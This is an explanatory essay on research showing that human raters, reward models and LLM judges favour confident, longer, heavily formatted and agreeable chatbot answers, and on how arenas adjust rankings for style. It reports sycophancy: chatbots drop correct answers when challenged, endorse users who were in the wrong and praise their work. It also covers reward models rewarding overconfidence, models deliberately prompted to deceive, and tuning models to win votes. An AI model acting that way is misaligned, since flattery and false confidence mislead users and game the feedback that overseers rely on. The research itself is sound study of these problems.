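Explanations make the problem worse because they look like evidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely it was that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were correct. The participants had little specialist knowledge and had to rely mainly on the models' explanations. They rated a correct answer as more likely to be right than an incorrect one only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally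 see, were higher for the correct answer about 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the wording of the answers conveyed little of it.

The researchers next had the models begin their explanations by stating that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their internal probabilities. They also varied the length from a bare statement of about 9 words to explanations with a median of around 100 words for two of the models. Participants' trust closely followed how confident the wording was. They also trusted longer explanations more, though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement.

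Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot that expressed uncertainty more accurately. They kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability, so that "not sure" appeared on answers with a low probability. With these responses, people's estimates were much closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which shows that readers can make good use of hedges when the hedges match the model's uncertainty.

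A model's stated confidence can also make readers more confident. In an experiment with 1,364 people, reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants became more confident after seeing a model's answer, especially if they also saw the model's stated confidence.

### The same bias in reward models

Developers use preference votes to train models as well as to rank them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from votes to predict which answer raters would prefer, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers can test the effect of stated confidence more cleanly on reward models than on people, because they can have a reward model score two copies of an answer that differ only in how confident they sound.

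In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, in which one answer is known to be better. They added a line to copies of the same answer, stating either high confidence (7 to 10) or low confidence (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the answer was the worse one of its pair. When the better answer stated low confidence and the worse one high confidence, the models picked the worse one much more often than they did without the added lines.

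The researchers also compared chatbots' confidence scores on multiple-choice questions before and after RLHF. The scores varied before RLHF, but afterwards most were near the top of the scale.

One of their remedies changes the reward during training:

new reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, the average is a running average of recent rewards, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average and states a confidence of 0.9 gains 2 × 1 × 0.4, or 0.8 points. An answer one point below average with the same confidence loses 0.8. High stated confidence now raises the reward only for answers that score above average. In the researchers' tests, the method made stated confidence more accurate, with little change in the share of correct answers. But the scores still come from the reward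 model, so a false answer that it scores above average will also gain from high stated confidence.

The bias has persisted in models since 2024. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led a major leaderboard. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and "The answer is" before others. All five models significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong answers. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. LLM judges, language models that stand in for human raters, have a similar tendency. Most of the judges tested in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) marked answers down for hedging, even though the hedge did not change whether the answer was correct.

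It is less clear how much this reveals about human raters. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models seldom contains explicit confidence scores, so the models' higher rewards for a "9" are extrapolated from other features rather than learned from people's votes on such scores. RLHF also does not always make a model more overconfident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a recent reward model, and its stated confidence did not change. It became more overconfident, and less accurate on open trivia questions, only when they added a penalty for long answers.

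### Do raters reward well-placed doubt?

People dislike some expressions of uncertainty but not others. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events with the help of advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind those who gave a range of outcomes, stated a numerical probability or called one event "more likely" than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, most participants who chose directly between two advisers leaned towards the one who included uncertainty, though people disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably". In all but one of the studies in a follow-up (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), people tended to be more willing to adopt a forecast over their own when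 it included a range.

These results suggest that a chatbot could admit doubt without losing much credibility if it gave odds or a range instead of apologising for not knowing. But they concern forecasts, where people know that certainty is impossible. A person who asks when a canal opened expects a date, and may take even well-phrased doubt as a sign that the chatbot doesn't know.

Ideally, raters would reward calibrated uncertainty, in which stated confidence matches the chance of being right. For example, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be correct. A single vote can hardly do this, because calibration can only be judged across many answers. In a longer version of the Marvin game, Zhou and colleagues gave participants feedback after each of 50 questions. When Marvin's hedges always marked wrong answers, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. When he was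 certain but wrong on five early questions, they made the right decision only 86% of the time on the later questions, even though his wording was reliable again. Arena visitors get no such feedback after voting.

People's trust in an answer changes once they learn whether it is correct. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants read chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine with an indicator of high or low confidence. The indicator shifted their trust only slightly, accounting for about 0.4% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. Participants rated correct answers barely more accurate than incorrect ones, 3.77 against 3.62. When the researchers revealed which answers were wrong, trust in those answers fell by 1.42 points, and trust in the correct ones rose by 0.45.

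Well-placed hedges can have a large effect even without feedback. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment on people working with an AI partner. When hedges were put on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong, people accepted 34% of the wrong turns, down from 59%, and their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. But this required already knowing which turns were wrong. When the hedges instead followed the AI's own uncertainty, as they would have to in a real chatbot, they landed on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones and had no significant effect on acceptance.

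A hedge may also mean different things to different raters. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), crowdworkers in seven languages read models' answers and gave a lower and an upper bound for how confident the model seemed. The researchers removed people who misread obvious expressions of certainty or doubt, yet some of the remaining raters gave ranges that did not overlap.

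Raters strongly dislike refusals, the most cautious response a chatbot can give. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people true and false answers by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with some refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. On average, they rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones, and were less satisfied with them by a similar amount. But they were still about 1.9 points more satisfied with definite answers, half of which were false, than with refusals. Refusals without a reason scored only 1.2. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were more frequent.

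Participants were less satisfied with individual refusals, but their overall opinion of the system did not depend on whether it refused. People also judge individual answers in a preference vote. Participants rated the system's other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. The experiment measured satisfaction with one answer at a time rather than votes between two, but it suggests that a model that guesses would usually win a vote against one that admits it doesn't know.

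There is little evidence on whether sounding confident raises a current model's rank. *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model* (micjm, 2026), an informal analysis of 12 models on an arena for coding agents, used an automated scorer to compare the closing messages from 3,000 contests. Models that sounded more confident did not rank higher. More condescending models appeared to, with a correlation of 0.57, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With only 12 models, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect of confidence. People voting on coding agents can also try out the code, which gives them less reason to rely on the tone of the message.

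## How far do length and formatting sway votes?

Length and formatting are easier to measure than tone because a computer can count an answer's words, headings and bullet points, so researchers have studied them across very large sets of votes. Longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win. The effect on any one vote is modest, but correcting for it moves some models by dozens of places in the rankings. It is unclear whether the correction makes a ranking more accurate, because a long, well-organised answer may be better.

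### How style control works

In the summer of 2024, Chatbot Arena's users were puzzled that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and that Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience of them suggested. *Does style matter?* (2024), by the LMSYS researchers who ran the site, attributed this partly to style. It introduced style control, which adds length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model to estimate each AI model's score with their effects removed.

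In terms of odds (a 75% chance of winning means odds of 3 to 1, or 3), the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula is:

ln(odds that A wins) = β_A − β_B

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and β is a model's strength before Arena converts it to the scale of its published scores. Style control adds a term for each of four features:

ln(odds that A wins) = β_A − β_B + γ₁(length) + γ₂(headers) + γ₃(bold) + γ₄(lists)

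Each bracket contains the difference between the two answers on that feature. For length, LMSYS counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) in answers A and B and divides the difference by the total, (A − B)/(A + B). A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives −0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but −0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescales every feature so that 1 stands for one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between two answers in the data.

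The calculation estimates model strength (the βs) and the effects of style (the γs) together. It can separate the two because each model's answers vary in length. If models tend to win when their answers are longer than their opponents', length gets a positive coefficient, and the adjustment lowers the scores of models that habitually write long answers.

The coefficient for length was 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 28% higher odds of winning (e^0.249 ≈ 1.28). Between two models with equal scores, an answer that much longer would win 56% of the time instead of 50%. This advantage is worth about 43 points on Arena's scale.

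The coefficients for formatting were far smaller, at 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Each corresponds to 2% to 3% higher odds. But these figures depend on what else is in the formula. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, since longer answers tend to contain more lists.

With all four features in the calculation, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, mainly because of the adjustment for formatting, which alone would have lifted it to 8th. The leading version of ChatGPT stayed first.

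Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. It made the unadjusted search ranking the default in August 2025 because style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reported that the style coefficients for text stayed fairly stable between April and July 2025.

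Arena uses the same technique to correct for biases unrelated to style. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its one-model chats into contests between two models chosen at random. In these contests, the answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias when it began counting the votes in May.

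### Emoji and tone

Style includes tone as well as headers and bullet points. In 2025, Arena's researchers noticed that new models had become more emotionally expressive. For *Sentiment Control*, they used a Gemini model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive (extremely enthusiastic, encouraging or cheerful). They added tone and the number of emoji to the formula.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very negative answers narrowly beat them, winning 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them and enjoy being insulted. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

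The percentages don't account for which models wrote the answers. If newer models are both more cheerful and more capable, they would win more often whatever their tone. A positive tone still had a clear advantage in the full calculation, which adjusts for the models' strengths. But Arena warned that cheerful answers may also be better in ways it had not measured.

### Bold text and vocabulary in French votes

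*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) gives a more detailed analysis, using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. The votes were on French-language conversations with 116 models. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA, and the other two are at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL. The researchers left out ties and measured only the text that people could see when they voted, because about 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

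The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. All figures are adjusted for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
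| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

The last column covers the 127,092 votes for which the researchers had every measurement. On those votes, the figure for bold text was 20.4% before they added length and language. The figures for code blocks (0.8%) and lists (1.7%) are too small to distinguish from zero.

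Between evenly matched models, 19.0% higher odds would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 54%, and 11.0% higher odds would raise it to just under 53%. The estimates for formatting mostly shrink when other features are added to the calculation, because long answers tend to have more of every feature. Researchers can't tell from the votes how much of an answer's success came from its bullet points and how much from the extra text in them. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore warn against treating any of these figures as the effect of one feature alone.

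The 8.3% figure for length is particularly hard to interpret because the full calculation also includes the number of different words in an answer divided by its total number of words, which falls automatically as an answer gets longer. Because the two measures overlap, 8.3% does not reflect the whole association between length and winning. These figures are also not directly comparable with Arena's from 2024, because LMSYS used relative differences between answers and the French researchers used absolute ones.

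Zilinskas and colleagues measured vocabulary variety as the average share of distinct words in a 50-word window moved along each answer. They chose this measure to avoid penalising long answers, and it was almost unrelated to length. The association between variety and winning remained when they left out common function words (11.7%) or capitalised words (13.3%), many of which are names.

Voters are unlikely to count repeated words, so this measure probably reflects something else they notice. That might be livelier writing, or it might be more specific content, since technical terms also raise the score.

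Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. In the full calculation, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds after a single exchange, but 3.1% after two or more. The figure for vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. About 89% of the votes came after a single exchange. People may rely less on layout once they have seen more of a model's work. But they choose whether to continue a conversation, so the difference may also reflect the questions or habits of those who do.

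Presentation explains little about any one vote. A calculation using the models' identities and the formatting of their answers classified 63.5% of votes correctly. Adding length and language raised this to only 64.2%.

Small advantages matter more in a ranking, which combines many votes. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, although the adjusted and unadjusted scores were still correlated at 0.93. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. In July 2026, Compar:IA's website ranked GPT-5.3 first with style control, which is on by default, and 47th without it.

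### Charts and tables in long reports

Chat answers leave less room for presentation than full reports do. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena where people upload data and a question, and two AI agents each analyse the data and write a report. The reports average 13 pages. Over four months, 779 people cast 2,038 votes on agents using 12 models, without knowing which model wrote which report.

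Sun and colleagues examined nine features of the reports and the work behind them. Each was associated with winning when considered alone, after adjusting for the models' strengths. When the researchers analyzed all nine together, four still had a clear association. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of winning by 1.68 for the number of figures, 1.59 for running time, 1.58 for the number of tables and 1.24 for the number of files. Word and page counts no longer had a clear association with winning, so length alone does not explain the votes.

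People could also give reasons for their choice, and did so for 1,751 votes. They said the report they chose was more complete in 61% of these votes, that it was more accurate in 49%, and that it had better charts in 32%. In one case, the winning report on house prices had compared several predictive models and tested them on held-out data. Such work takes time and produces tables, so the features that went with winning may partly reflect a more thorough analysis.

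### Is style a bias or part of quality?

Style control corrects a ranking if voters favor presentation for its own sake, but distorts it if presentation is part of what makes an answer good. For example, a recipe that includes the oven temperature is longer than one that omits it, and more useful. When LMSYS introduced the method, it acknowledged that explaining the reasoning behind an answer can make the answer both longer and better.

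Formatting can also help readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite *A meta-analysis of how signaling affects learning with media* (Schneider, Beege and colleagues, 2018), which combined 103 studies and found that, on average, headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they had learned. Those people were studying rather than choosing between chatbots, but voters also have to find the important parts of an answer.

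Some details of the French votes suggest that people prefer extra length and formatting where they are useful. In comparisons between answers of below-average length, one standard deviation more length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% between longer answers. This would make sense if short answers often leave out something people want. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds on programming tasks but 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks. The researchers sorted the tasks by keywords without checking how well this worked, so the differences between tasks are only suggestive.

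Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that adjusting their rankings for style brought them closer to seven tests of ability that don't depend on votes. If style were purely a bias, the adjustment should have done so. The unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure that covered 38 of the models. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.635. The formatting adjustment lowered the correlation with all seven tests.

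The differences between the unadjusted and formatting-adjusted rankings could all be due to chance, and some of the tests covered only ten models. The broad index also omits GPT-5.3, so it can't be used to check whether that model deserved its rise from 47th place to first. The results therefore don't show that style control makes a ranking worse, but they also don't support treating the adjusted ranking as more accurate.

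A model's fall after adjustment for style is poor evidence that voters had overrated it. In the French data, the change in a model's score had a correlation of −0.98 with how heavily it formatted its answers. Two models with the same formatting habits would therefore lose about the same amount, even if one used headings to organise good advice and the other used them to decorate bad advice. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings, so that readers can see how much a model's position depends on the adjustment.

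Better presentation may also lead people to vote for a less accurate report. Sun and colleagues had three LLM judges compare 500 of the report pairs that people had voted on. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs (40.5%), whereas the individual judges chose it in 68% to 78%.

In one of the 500 pairs, about survival times, the voter preferred the report with stronger charts. Two of the judges pointed out that the other report had correctly handled cases whose outcome was still unknown, and had not treated the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. Mistakes on either point may not be visible in a clear, attractive chart.

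The comparison is biased in the judges' favour, because they themselves had decided which reports were more correct. With only 37 pairs, the people's result is also consistent with choosing at random. Still, it provides no evidence that people tend to vote for the more correct report when the other has better charts.

Researchers need experiments to find out how much presentation itself changes people's choices. Steyvers and colleagues came close to such a test for length when they varied models' explanations. Participants trusted longer explanations more, which supports the view that length can mislead, but they were judging single answers rather than voting between two.

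An arena could measure the effect of formatting on votes by showing some voters an answer with bold text and headings and others the same words without them. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues call for the same kind of experiment and predict that, if formatting works by guiding readers to the important points, removing it will change more votes after a single exchange than after several.

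## Do raters prefer answers that agree with them or praise them?

Raters favour some sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is accurate or warranted. They mainly favour answers that side with them in personal matters, and respond less consistently to open praise. Today's chatbots already seem to be about as agreeable as most people want.

### Agreement, backing down and praise

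Sycophancy in a chatbot can mean agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, giving up a correct answer when the user challenges it, or praising the user's work more than it deserves. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the chatbot too flattering and agreeable.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) reports the first systematic tests of these behaviours in realistic tasks. All five chatbots tested were sycophantic. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer, even while saying they were unsure. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 said it had made a mistake on 42% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 98%, often after answering correctly. The chatbots also gave warmer feedback on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution if the user claimed to like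 it.

A chatbot can be fairly resistant to pressure to change its answers and still be prone to flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated some of the tests on GPT-5.4-mini, a recent OpenAI model. They compared the ordinary model with a version given hidden instructions to put agreement above accuracy. After repeated challenges from a simulated user, the ordinary model ended with the right answer 59.6% of the time and the agreeable version 8.7%. But the ordinary model flattered at least as often. Excluding ties, it gave warmer feedback on work the user claimed to like in 94.7% of comparisons, against 90.4% for the agreeable version.

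Raters in a blind vote can still see which answer agrees with them or compliments them, so their votes can reward agreement and praise. They can reward a model for backing down only if they challenge its answer before voting. Most votes on Compar:IA came after a single exchange, before the rater had challenged either answer.

Who wrote the prompt also matters. Arena voters write their own prompts, so an answer that agrees with the user agrees with the person judging it. Paid raters often judge answers to prompts someone else wrote, so they have less reason to enjoy any praise in them.

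### Does agreement predict a win?

To find out whether raters had encouraged sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public collection of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 decided which answer in each pair had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness, humour and agreement with the user. A regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to the crowdworkers' choices:

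P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they are equal, and each α is that feature's weight. If agreement had a weight of 0.24 and the answers were otherwise equal, the one that agreed more with the rater would win 56% of the time.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. Its effect was about the largest of any single feature, and about as large as the advantage LMSYS later found on Arena for an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

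The feature also covers answers that are not sycophantic. If someone mentions that they are vegetarian and asks for a recipe, the answer without meat matches their preferences better and is also the better answer, so a rater who chooses it is not rewarding flattery.

### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where agreeing with the user meant saying something false. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as "climate change is a hoax" and "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". In each prompt, a user stated one of these and asked for a comment. The sycophantic answer was a paragraph arguing that the user was right. To make it convincing, they told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

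They then used the reward model behind Claude 2 to compare these paragraphs with two kinds of correction. The sycophantic paragraph scored higher than a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", for 95% of the misconceptions. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic paragraph. But among the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the sycophantic paragraph scored higher 45% of the time.

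Crowdworkers compared the sycophantic paragraphs only with the explained corrections. Five of them judged each pair, for a total of 1,330 votes. They tended to prefer the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The paper charts these results without stating percentages.

The experiment is weaker evidence that raters prefer agreement than the word "sycophantic" suggests. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up. When they chose a false answer, they probably found it convincing, like the raters who miss errors in other studies. The reward model's 95% is also hard to interpret, because the comparison was between a full paragraph and a single sentence that gave no reasons.

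### Agreement in real votes

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated votes by whether the user's claim was valid. The researchers, at Meta, sampled conversations from Chatbot Arena, hh-rlhf and Community Alignment (a dataset of choices by people in five countries) and kept those in which the user had made a claim. A Gemini model judged whether the claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what they said. In a check on 299 examples, the model's judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three researchers 92% of the time.

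In the Arena votes, raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user in 28.4% of comparisons and the one that agreed less in 19.8%. In the rest, the two answers agreed with the user equally. So when one answer agreed more than the other, it won about 59% of the time. The table gives the gap between the first two percentages, in percentage points, for each dataset and several kinds of claim.

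| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where the user was right, as it should if raters care about accuracy. The exception is the 23.4-point gap in Arena for invalid claims about morals or relationships, where voters seem to have favoured answers that backed users who should have been corrected. Crowdworkers judging similar claims in hh-rlhf barely favoured such answers, and those in Community Alignment slightly preferred answers that did not back the user.

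Arena voters may behave differently because they are the ones being corrected, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. The 23.4-point figure may also be rough, because the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons and used a language model to decide which moral claims were invalid. If the better of two models also happened to be the more agreeable one, the gap would overstate the appeal of agreement.

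*ELEPHANT* (2025), a test of sycophancy in personal matters, compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for advice, about two-thirds of them from PRISM. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's view of the problem. Raters may therefore have rewarded tact as much as agreement.

### Advice about people's own quarrels

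The strongest evidence that people like being told they are right comes from experiments on personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 chatbots took the user's side, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. On 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the chatbots endorsed the poster's behaviour 51% of the time on average.

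The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum, then read an answer that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that did one or the other.

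The table shows how ratings by people who received endorsement differed from ratings by people who received disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
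| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the endorsing adviser more, by about 6% to 9% in the experiment on tone and the live chat. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Neither a warmer, more human tone nor being told that a person had written the answer changed how far participants believed they were in the right, so the endorsement seems to have mattered more than how it was presented.

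Participants rated one adviser rather than voting between two, but their ratings suggest that an answer taking the user's side would usually beat one that condemned them. The ratings don't show how it would do against a neutral answer, which Cheng and colleagues left out because participants often read neutral answers as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the disapproving answers may have been unfair.

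In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added the missing neutral option and came closer to a blind vote. They had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed the user's views, one questioned them and one stayed impartial. All three had the same instructions on tone and formatting. Asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

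### How much flattery is enough?

People seem to want some agreement, but only up to a point. In Naveed and Fain's user study, 200 people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. These were the ordinary model, a mildly agreeable version, a highly agreeable version, and an "objective" version told to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful.

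The objective version kept to correct answers best in the earlier tests, with 81.9% right after repeated challenges, but participants liked it least. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.78 points lower than the ordinary model for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. However, neither agreeable version scored significantly higher than the ordinary model on any of these measures.

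The policy questions had no correct answers, so this isn't evidence that people prefer inaccurate ones. It is also unclear whether the objective version lost points for disagreeing or for how it disagreed, since its instructions affected both.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that participants slightly disliked extra sycophancy. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. They first stated which way they were leaning, and for some decisions they then talked to a chatbot. Of the arguments the chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning in the ordinary version and 77% in a more sycophantic version. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

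The differences are tiny, and the last is not quite statistically significant, but a strong preference for more flattery should have been obvious in an experiment with about 10,000 conversations. The result is compatible with the experiments on personal conflicts, because those compared endorsement with disapproval or neutrality rather than with an ordinary chatbot, which is already agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models, and every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

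Too much praise can make people suspicious. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either shifted towards their opinion or kept a balanced view, and either paid compliments or stayed neutral in tone. Shifting towards the participant's opinion made the chatbot seem more authentic and more trustworthy when its tone was neutral, but less authentic and less trustworthy when it also paid compliments. People may therefore be more easily won over by agreement without compliments, which is harder to recognise as flattery.

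Human raters also seem less susceptible to sycophancy than LLM judges. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), researchers altered answers to introduce particular biases and compared them with other versions. People preferred the sycophantic answers about 50% of the time, as if they were indifferent, while LLM judges preferred them about 75% to 85% of the time. An arena that used LLM judges to save money could reward flattery more than its human voters did.

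### Is a preference for agreement a mistake?

A rater who is trying to choose the more accurate answer can end up choosing the one that agrees with them. Someone who believes that sugar makes children hyperactive will mark down an answer that denies it because they think it is wrong. The PRISM user who dismissed correct replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda may have done this. Such a rater is mistaken about the facts but doesn't necessarily enjoy flattery. To distinguish mistaken beliefs from a taste for flattery, researchers could show the same pair of answers to people who hold the belief and to people who have no opinion on it.

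Raters can also mistake agreement for good judgment. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described the chatbots that endorsed them as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the stated source, endorsement changed people's views more when they thought the adviser was objective. These participants apparently wanted an impartial opinion and thought they had received one.

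Other raters want something besides accuracy. In the experiment with three unlabelled chatbots, people who chose the affirming one were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often mentioned objective advice. Someone upset after a quarrel isn't making a mistake by preferring the answer that makes them feel understood, as long as they don't also take it as a fair verdict on who was right. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users likewise value its validation as emotional support, while others complain that they can no longer trust its opinion of their work.

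People can also learn from an adviser they know to be biased. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people leaning in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made their answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. The researchers suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. The more sycophantic version did not moderate people's choices, perhaps because it flattered them more than they were used to.

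A preference that makes sense at the time may still have drawbacks that appear later. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with the affirming chatbot found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them than those with the neutral one. But by the end they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. Arena visitors vote within minutes of reading an answer, too soon for such an effect to influence their choice.

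## What happens when models are tuned to win votes?

Tuning a model to win votes can weaken the link between votes and accuracy, because it rewards whatever pleases raters, including answers with errors they don't notice.

Suppose raters give an answer ten points of approval for being correct and three for being confident and neatly formatted. Untuned models differ a lot in accuracy and only a little in polish, so differences in their approval ratings mostly reflect accuracy. A developer who wants more approval will look for the easiest points to gain, and making a model sound surer may take days while making it more knowledgeable may take months. A ranking based on approval then becomes misleading if some developers add more polish than others, or if the polish makes answers less accurate.

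Tuning for approval can also improve accuracy if the model can produce correct answers and raters can recognise them. Experiments on RLHF show how important both conditions are.

### Training on raters' approval

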